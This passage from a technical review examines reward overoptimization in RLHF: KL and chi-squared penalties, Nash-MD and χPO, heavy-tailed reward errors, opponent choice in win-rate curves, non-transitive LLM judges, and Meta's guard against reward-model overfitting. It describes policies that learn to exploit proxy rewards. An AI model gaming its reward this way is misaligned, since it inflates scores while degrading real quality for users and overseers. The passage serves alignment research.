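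In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, PPO still limited how far each update moved the policy from a recent version of itself, which slowed its movement away from the starting policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they don't know why.

Later work also suggests that a KL penalty has limited power. In 2026, Liu and colleagues found similar reward hacking at every penalty weight they tried. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a penalty limits the damage from a faulty proxy but doesn't correct the proxy. It adds that recent large training runs have succeeded without a KL penalty. But the run it describes used rule-based rewards, so it is weak evidence about learned judges.

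*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a more favourable result for limiting KL distance. It compares training with no penalty, with a KL penalty, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference policy, and with gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients. The researchers tuned the strength of each method for each model size. Training with no penalty usually improved only modestly on the starting policy, while the KL penalty worked reasonably well. Gradient regularization did best in most cases, especially with weaker reward models. Resets did slightly better with the strongest reward model, where hacking was less common.

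These results don't contradict those of Gao and colleagues, because a penalized policy can finish with a higher gold score than an unpenalized one just by stopping before the score starts to fall. To show that a penalty improves the curve, an experiment has to compare gold scores at equal KL distances or at the best checkpoint from each run.

### A KL penalty in a game between policies

Pairwise preference models allow a different objective, in which the policy tries to beat an opponent that is also free to improve. Munos and colleagues describe this as a game between two policies, π and π′. In the version with a KL penalty, π receives

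P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that an answer from π beats one from π′, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Each policy's payoff falls as it moves away from the reference policy and rises as its opponent does. Munos and colleagues add the penalty partly because a preference model may be more accurate on answers similar to those from the reference policy.

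They prove that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a policy π* that no opponent can beat once both sides pay the penalty. To find its form, fix the opponent at π*. The opponent's penalty is then a constant, and what remains is the standard problem of maximizing a reward minus a KL penalty. The reward for an answer y is its chance of beating π*, so the solution takes the same form as for online IPO:

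π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ)

The equilibrium appears on both sides, so an algorithm has to approach it step by step. Munos and colleagues do this with Nash-MD. It repeats three steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy to form an opponent, π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−w) · π_ref(y)^w, where w is the weight on the reference policy.
2. Find each answer's chance of beating this opponent.
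3. Multiply each answer's probability under the mixture by exp(η · P(y ≻ π_mix)), where η is the learning rate, and rescale the results to sum to 1.

For example, if there are only two possible answers, and the current policy gives one a probability of 0.9 while the reference policy gives it 0.5, the geometric mixture with weight w = 0.25 on the reference policy gives it 0.84.

In the theoretical version, w equals ητ and shrinks towards zero as training continues. After T steps, the KL distance of the equilibrium from the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 nats takes about 8,000 steps. The theorem assumes a table that stores a separate probability for every answer, so the bound isn't guaranteed for a neural network. Nash-MD has the advantage of not needing to store earlier policies.

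The version for language models keeps w fixed. It mixes probabilities one token at a time because sampling from the mixture of whole answers isn't feasible. Calandriello and colleagues combined this opponent with the IPO loss to create IPO-MD, which samples both answers in each pair from the mixture. In theory, IPO-MD and the fixed-weight version of Nash-MD converge to the same policy for the same w and τ.

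With w above zero, that policy is the best response to a mixture instead of to itself, so it is not generally the equilibrium of the original game. Calandriello and colleagues show that the mixture is the equilibrium of a game with a stronger penalty, τ/(1 − w), which is about 0.13 when τ = 0.1 and w = 0.25. In their 2024 summarization experiment, adding the mixture made no clear difference. Online IPO won 51.5% of comparisons with IPO-MD, and the standard deviation across repeated runs was 2.4 percentage points.

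### How far the equilibrium can move

Because π* has the same form as the online IPO solution, the limit of 1/(2τ) nats applies to it too. The limit is tighter if π* beats the reference policy only narrowly. Let Z be the average of exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ) over the reference policy's answers, which is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The KL distance is then

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = 1/(2τ) − log Z

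By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Therefore log Z is at least P(π_ref ≻ π*)/τ, which equals (1 − P(π* ≻ π_ref))/τ. Substituting this gives

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≤ (P(π* ≻ π_ref) − 1/2)/τ ≤ 1/(2τ)

With τ = 0.1, an equilibrium that beats the reference policy in 70% of comparisons is at most 2 nats from it in KL distance, compared with the general limit of 5 nats.

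The limit helps explain a result from Calandriello and colleagues, who trained policies with τ between 0.1 and 10. Online IPO and online DPO performed similarly at small τ, but IPO's win rate fell much faster than DPO's as τ increased. At τ = 10, the exact IPO solution lies within 0.05 nats of the reference policy, so it can barely improve on that policy.

Any bounded reward, including a scalar one, gives a similar limit on KL distance, so the limit isn't a special benefit of comparing answers. With a KL penalty of weight τ, the best policy must score at least as well after the penalty as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero. Its average gain in reward must therefore be at least τ times its KL distance, so the distance is at most the gain divided by τ. For scores between 0 and 1 with τ = 0.1, the distance is at most 10 nats.

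A small KL distance doesn't guarantee high gold quality either. Suppose the reference policy produces answer A 1% of the time and answer B 99% of the time. The preference model predicts that A beats B 90% of the time, but people actually prefer B 90% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy produces A 36% of the time, at a KL distance of only 1 nat from the reference policy. Its predicted win rate against the reference policy is 64%, but its true win rate is 36%.

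### Large errors at almost no KL distance

If the reward is unbounded, a policy can exploit extreme reward errors while staying close to the reference policy in KL. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that with heavy-tailed rewards, for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

Suppose the probability that a reference answer scores above t is 1/t³, for t above 1. Then one answer in a trillion scores above 10,000. A policy that writes such answers one time in a thousand raises its average score by about 15. Its KL distance is about 0.02 nats, because the change affects so few answers. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a KL distance of at least 112 nats.

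If true quality has light tails, a small KL distance keeps it close to its starting value. The penalty has therefore prevented serious harm in the example, but the policy is only about as good as before training, despite its huge proxy score.

This can't happen when the reward is a win probability. Because the reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy 0.02 nats from its starting point can raise its average reward by at most 0.1. A scalar judge with a fixed scale is limited in the same way. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that bounding a reward can create its own errors, since a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

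In 2024, the researchers also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored random token sequences with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The sequence found by search in the earlier example raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL distance of 13.35 nats, which is a very small gain for that distance.

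Overoptimization can occur even when the error has light tails. The paper proves that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall instead, so the paper suggests that real errors depend on quality.

If a proxy's error depends on true quality, selecting for higher proxy scores can stop improving quality. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for answers whose quality lies outside the range −1 to 1, but it adds normal noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 to answers within that range. The proxy is therefore right on average at every level of quality, but the highest proxy scores belong almost entirely to mediocre answers with large positive noise. According to the paper,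 average quality tends to 0 as the required proxy score rises. The correct limit appears to be 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need slightly less noise to reach a given score. With either limit, average quality stops improving while the proxy score keeps rising.

Sampling from the reference policy may also miss errors that training later exposes, such as the strategy that Liu and colleagues' policies learned only after hundreds of steps.

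### Chi-squared regularization

KL distance depends on the logarithm of π/π_ref, so it grows slowly when a rare answer becomes common. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this makes a KL penalty too weak for training on a fixed set of comparisons. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the ratio itself:

D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · E_{y ∼ π_ref} [ (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² ]

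A related quantity, the coverage coefficient C, is the average of π/π_ref over the trained policy's answers, and equals 1 + 2D_χ². C is low when the reference policy often produces the kinds of answers that the trained policy produces.

The coverage coefficient C is 2 for the polite policy and 8.2 for the inventing policy, although both have the same KL distance. If a reward model's typical error on differences between reference answers is ε, its average error when comparing a policy's answers with reference answers is at most √C · ε. That limit is 1.4ε for the polite policy and 2.9ε for the inventing one. A high C shows that a policy relies on answers the data may cover poorly, though it doesn't prove that the policy is bad.

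Huang and colleagues turned this idea into χPO, a small change to DPO. It replaces DPO's log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), which corresponds to penalizing chi-squared divergence and KL distance together. It also clips extreme margins. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty alone can multiply an answer's probability by up to about 22,000. With both penalties, the largest factor is on the order of 11.

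The following example, adapted from theirs, has four possible answers. Two are common: a safe answer with a true reward of 0.5 and another with a true reward of 0. The other two are rare, with true rewards of 1 and 0. With 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. In that case, the reward model cannot tell the rare answers apart, and here it swaps their rewards.

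| Policy | Safe answer | Good rare answer | Bad rare answer | Bad common answer | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 49% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 40% | under 0.1% | 60% | 0.3% | 0.20 |
| KL and chi-squared penalties, β = 0.1 | 93% | under 0.1% | 3% | 4% | 0.47 |

With the KL penalty alone, the policy ends up worse than the reference policy and writes the safe answer less often, even though the data favour that answer. Doubling β for the KL penalty raises its result to about 0.42, so part of the gap comes from using the same β for both methods. Huang and colleagues show that in examples of this kind, the error under the best KL penalty shrinks far more slowly as the data grow.

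The main theorem for χPO limits how far the trained policy's true reward can fall below that of any other policy. With n comparisons, the shortfall is at most of order √(C/n), where C is the other policy's coverage coefficient. The result for DPO depends instead on the worst coverage among all the policies it might choose. If the theorem's assumptions hold, some of the decline seen in offline training can therefore be avoided without more data.

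However, the assumptions are strong. Preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model, the compared answers must come from the reference policy, and the network must be able to represent the best penalized policy. The error bound also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the ideal β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know.

The chi-squared method that Nguyen and colleagues tested on a language model in 2025 avoided the decline they saw with DPO. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a related approach with a separate reward model. Its penalty grows as an answer's internal features move away from those typical of the fine-tuned starting model. The reward model is likely to be more reliable on answers with typical features.

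The guarantee is weaker for general preference models, which allow cyclic preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can, in general, find an approximate Nash equilibrium from data that cover only the target policy well. One likely reason is that an equilibrium policy must do well against every opponent, so the data must also show how its answers compare with others. A version of χPO that trains through repeated self-play has a guarantee, but it needs broader coverage than the scalar case, though far less than coverage of every possible policy.

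## How the choice of opponent changes the curve

Pairwise curves usually plot a win rate, which, unlike an average gold score, depends on the opponent. Changing the opponent can make an overoptimization curve steeper or flatter, move its peak, or reverse its direction.

### The average win rate in self-play

Many pairwise methods use self-play, in which both answers in a comparison come from the current policy. The average win rate is then always one half. To see why, draw two answers, y and y′, from the same policy π. Swapping their names changes nothing, so P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) have the same average. For every pair, the two probabilities add up to 1, so

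P(π ≻ π) = 1/2

The average self-play reward is 0.5 for any policy and any preference model whose preference between two answers doesn't depend on their order. It stays at 0.5 even if training raises the policy's gold score from 0 to 5 and then lowers it to 3.

The policy can still learn, because different answers get different rewards. Munos and colleagues subtract 1/2 from each reward, so an answer that wins 60% of the time gets +0.1 and one that wins 40% gets −0.1. The rewards average to zero, but training still makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely.

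In Nash-MD, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, so the average reward can rise above one half. But because the opponent changes at every step, rewards from different steps aren't comparable, and measuring progress requires a fixed opponent.

### Weak opponents hide a decline

Suppose the gold judge's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so that a policy's win rate is σ(policy's gold score − opponent's gold score). Suppose also that further training lowers the policy's gold score from 5 to 3.

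| Opponent's gold score | Win rate before the fall | Win rate after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 4.7% | 0.7% |

The same loss of quality looks severe against the middle opponent and minor against the other two. If all of a policy's answers have the same score, the opponent changes the steepness of the curve but not the location of its peak.

Against a weak opponent, a smaller decline can be hard to distinguish from sampling noise. If the score falls from 5 to 4.5, the win rate against the opponent at 0 drops by 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.3 points for the 2,048 prompts that Tang and colleagues used. Against the opponent at 3, the win rate drops by 6.3 points, with a standard error of 1.1. Tang and colleagues' strong opponent, a policy trained on the gold judge's preferences, helped to avoid this problem.

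In 2024, Munos and colleagues compared 14 summarization policies with one another, using PaLM 2 as the judge. All 13 trained policies beat the starting policy in 94% to 99% of comparisons, which makes them look almost equally good. One of them beat the starting policy 94.3% of the time and a policy trained on scalar rewards did so 99.0% of the time, but when these two were compared directly, the first won only 14.8% of the time.

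The Bradley–Terry formula accounts for this result almost exactly. Win rates of 99.0% and 94.3% correspond to score gaps of about 4.6 and 2.8 over the starting policy. With a difference of 1.8, the formula predicts that the lower-scoring policy wins 14% of head-to-head comparisons.

The losing policy had trained against the fixed starting policy, which may have been too weak an opponent for training as well. Once a policy wins nearly every comparison, improving its answers can barely raise its reward. The best results came from mixed opponents that gave the reference policy a weight of 12.5% to 37.5%. Munos and colleagues used the same settings for all their pairwise methods without tuning each one, so tuning could change the ranking.

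### Average score and win rate can disagree

A win rate ignores the size of each win, so it can rank policies differently from their average scores. Suppose the gold judge always prefers the answer with the higher score. A steady policy always scores 1. A risky policy scores 3 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, for an average of 1.4. The risky policy wins 60% of the time whether its opponent always scores 0 or always scores 2. The steady policy always beats the first opponent and never beats the second.

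A judge that is less certain when scores are close reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the steady policy beats the opponent that scores 0 in 73% of comparisons, and the risky policy beats it in 68%.

Munos and colleagues give another example that follows the Bradley–Terry model. Three answers have scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20, and the policy must give the worst answer twice the probability of the best. The policy with the highest average score, 0.73, gives the worst answer two thirds of the time and the best one third. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 0.69 but beats the first policy in 50.5% of comparisons. Without the constraint, always giving the best answer would be best by both measures. A real network may face similar constraints, because each parameter affects many answers.

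This matters for overoptimization because the damage may be rare but severe. Suppose the gold judge always picks the higher-scoring answer, and every answer from an early checkpoint scores 1. At a later checkpoint, 95% of answers score 1.5 and the other 5% are gibberish that scores −20. The average score falls from 1 to about 0.4, but the win rate against an opponent that always scores 1.2 rises from 0% to 95%.

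### When policies beat one another in a circle

Three policies can beat one another in a cycle even if every answer has a single score and the judge always prefers the higher one. The example below is a version of nontransitive dice. A training run passes through checkpoints A, B and C, each of which produces three kinds of answer equally often.

| Checkpoint | Scores of its answers | Average score | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C |
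|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| B (middle) | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | 44% | 50% | 56% |
| C (end) | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 56% | 44% | 50% |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible pairings. As the run moves from A to B to C, its win rate against A falls and then rises, its win rate against B falls steadily, and its win rate against C rises and then falls. The curve against C looks like overoptimization, although the average score never changes. The swings can be much larger if the judge's preferences between individual answers are also cyclic.

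In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in LLM judges' preferences among 20 language models from 2023 and 2024. They used prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark and had each judge compare each pair of answers in both orders. In four sets of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of prompts, compared with 21% to 23% for the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo.

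With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, inconsistencies were most common when the three models were similar in quality. Checkpoints from one training run are often similar, so they may be especially prone to these inconsistencies. Yet Xu and colleagues found no complete cycles between models when they averaged over all prompts and both response orders. A few cycles appeared when they showed each pair in only one random order.

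The choice of opponent affected the rankings. Xu and colleagues ranked the models 20 times, using each model in turn as the fixed opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Some of these changes may be noise, since models with similar win rates easily swap places. Comparing every pair of models and fitting one Bradley–Terry score to each slightly raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human-voted ranking, from 0.950 to 0.964.

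In the 2024 PaLM 2 comparisons, the policy trained against an opponent that gave the reference policy a weight of 12.5% beat all 13 others head to head. Five of those had higher win rates against the starting policy, but by less than a percentage point, which could be chance. The comparisons also contain a cycle, in which the scalar-trained policy beat the self-play policy, which beat a policy averaged over its training run, which beat the scalar-trained policy. Each won about 51% of comparisons, so the cycle could also be chance.

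In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) report a similar reversal with newer models. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma policies with six methods and compared the two best checkpoints from each. The two checkpoints from magnetic preference optimization (MPO) beat the starting policy in 71.9% and 70.2% of comparisons. The two Nash-MD checkpoints did slightly better, at 72.8% and 72.9%. But the MPO checkpoints beat the Nash-MD checkpoints in all four pairings, with win rates from 50.8% to 53.6%.

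Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that their preference model is non-transitive. However, the result isn't a cycle, because the starting policy loses to both methods, and a reversal doesn't require cyclic preferences. For example, the steady policy does better than the risky policy against the opponent at 0, but the risky policy wins 60% of their direct comparisons. The reported margins are also small, and each win rate comes from 1,000 comparisons on only 100 prompts.

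### What papers on game-theoretic training measure

For game-theoretic methods that look for a Nash equilibrium without a KL penalty, the natural measure of success is the duality gap. If the best possible opponent wins a share m of comparisons against a policy, the gap is

m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1

The gap is 0 at equilibrium, where m is one half. If A, B and C were the only policies available, the gap for A would be 1/9, because C beats A in 5/9 of comparisons. A policy that chose among the three at random would have a gap of 0.

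The duality gap avoids the choice of opponent because it always uses the strongest one. Zhou and colleagues could compute a version of it with KL penalties in simulations with 10 or 100 possible answers. No one can search through every possible opponent for a language model, so experimenters report win rates against a few chosen ones.

The duality gap also depends on the preference model that defines the game. A policy could reach a gap of 0 under a learned proxy and still produce answers that people dislike. Detecting this requires an evaluator other than the judge used in training, which some studies lack.

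| Study | Judge in training | Judge in evaluation | Opponent | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo's answers | 3 or 6 rounds |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | General preference model | GPT-4 Turbo | Reference answers | 3 rounds |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma preference model | The same Gemma model | Starting policy and rival methods | 10 epochs |
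| Umer and colleagues, 2026 | General preference model | GPT-4 Turbo | The benchmark's fixed answers | Up to 5 passes |

Zhang's and Umer's teams trained against one judge and evaluated with another, and both saw win rates fall late in some runs. Zhou and colleagues instead treated their preference model as the ground truth and gave the training algorithms direct access to it. This suited their question of how quickly each method finds the equilibrium, but the experiment can't reveal overoptimization because there is no gap between proxy and gold.

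Even so, some of their curves rise and then fall. MPO's win rate against the starting policy was 58.5% after six epochs, 71.9% after seven and 66.3% after ten. An error in the proxy can't explain this drop, because the same model provided the preferences for training and evaluation. The policy may have overfit the training prompts, or training may have been unstable. Self-play also rewards beating the current policy, which isn't the same as beating the starting one. A falling win rate alone therefore doesn't prove overoptimization.

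### Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Orca-2.5. In each round, the policy wrote five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo rated them alongside its own answer. The policy then trained on pairs of answers with clearly different ratings. Their main benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, also uses GPT-4-Turbo as both judge and opponent. The policy was thus trained to beat GPT-4-Turbo's answers as judged by GPT-4-Turbo, which is almost exactly what the benchmark tests.

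They also used MT-Bench, in which a language model scores answers to 80 two-part questions on a scale of 1 to 10. In their largest run, with about 100,000 prompts per round, scores on the two benchmarks diverged.

| Round | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.0% | 10.8% | 6.88 |
| 1 | 10.7% | 9.0% | 6.53 |
| 2 | 16.9% | 14.6% | 7.42 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 21.8% | 7.21 |
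| 4 | 29.1% | 22.9% | 7.24 |
| 5 | 35.0% | 32.1% | 6.75 |
| 6 | 34.4% | 33.1% | 6.97 |

The raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate was about five times as high after six rounds, while the MT-Bench score peaked in the second round and then fell almost to its starting level. This could be overoptimization that AlpacaEval 2 did not show because it used the training judge. The evidence is limited because the benchmarks use different prompts and MT-Bench is small. If scores vary by about 2 points between questions, each MT-Bench average has a standard error of about 0.2.

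The two benchmarks also disagreed in another run by Rosset and colleagues. They pooled the training pairs from three rounds, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them from the original starting point. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 18.3%, down from 25.0% with the original order, but the MT-Bench score was 7.70, up from 7.48. The win rates match Tang and colleagues' finding that shuffling online data removes much of its advantage, but the MT-Bench scores don't.

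### Comparing each version with the last

Developers often test a new model against the one it will replace. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta did this across 15 versions of its social chat models. Meta trained on scalar scores but used both its scalar and its pairwise preference models to estimate how often each new version beat the previous one, partly to guard against reward hacking. The two preference models shared training data, so they may share errors.

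Before launch, human annotators preferred each new version to the previous one in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward models predicted 53.6% to 57.6%. Annotators also compared the models with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o, and the win rate rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that rise corresponds to an average win rate of 52.3% at each of the four steps, which is consistent with the human comparisons between versions. If the reward models' predictions had been right, the gains would have added up to a win rate of 52% to 67% against GPT-4o for version 7. The overestimate was therefore easier to see against a fixed opponent than between consecutive versions.

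Comparisons with the previous version can also mislead when preferences form a cycle. If a developer released the models from the earlier example in the order A, C, B, A, each new release would beat the one before it in 56% of comparisons, but the final model would be no better than the first.

Version 12, released after the public launch in July 2024, had a reward-model win rate over the previous version of 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In a seven-day test with real users, active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The Meta team attributes the failure to overfitting to the reward model. It now aims for reward-model win rates of about 60% and treats 65% as the limit. Later versions stayed within the limit and engagement improved again, but the evidence for the rule is largely this one failure.

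The limit also applies only to comparisons with the previous version, where it restricts the size of each step. Against a fixed opponent, a steadily improving model should eventually pass 65%. These tests measure engagement, so they show whether the reward models predicted user behaviour, not whether the answers were better.

### What an experiment should report

An experimenter who plots win rates should use several fixed opponents of different strengths, such as the starting policy, a policy near the expected peak and a stronger outside model. At least one should win about half of its comparisons with the trained policy, because win rates near 50% respond most to changes in quality. The experimenter can generate the opponents' answers once and reuse them for every checkpoint. Comparing checkpoints directly with each other also helps, since a policy that has passed its peak should lose to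 an earlier checkpoint.

The judge should compare each pair of responses in both orders, and the experimenter should average the two probabilities. Xu and colleagues found that, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this gave fewer inconsistencies than choosing one order at random. With ten checkpoints, three opponents and 1,000 prompts, using both orders takes 60,000 judgments. Comparing every pair of checkpoints as well would add 90,000.

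The gold judge needs to be separate from the model that supplies the training reward. It should also differ from the model that writes the opponent's answers, because a judge may favour text like its own.

If the gold judge can score single answers, the experimenter should report the average score and the spread as well as the win rate. The spread would reveal a small share of very bad answers. The judge should read each answer alone, because its scores can depend on the other answers it sees. In Rosset and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-Turbo gave its own fixed answers an average of 4.59 out of 6 beside one policy's answers and 4.87 beside a weaker policy's, apparently on the same prompts.
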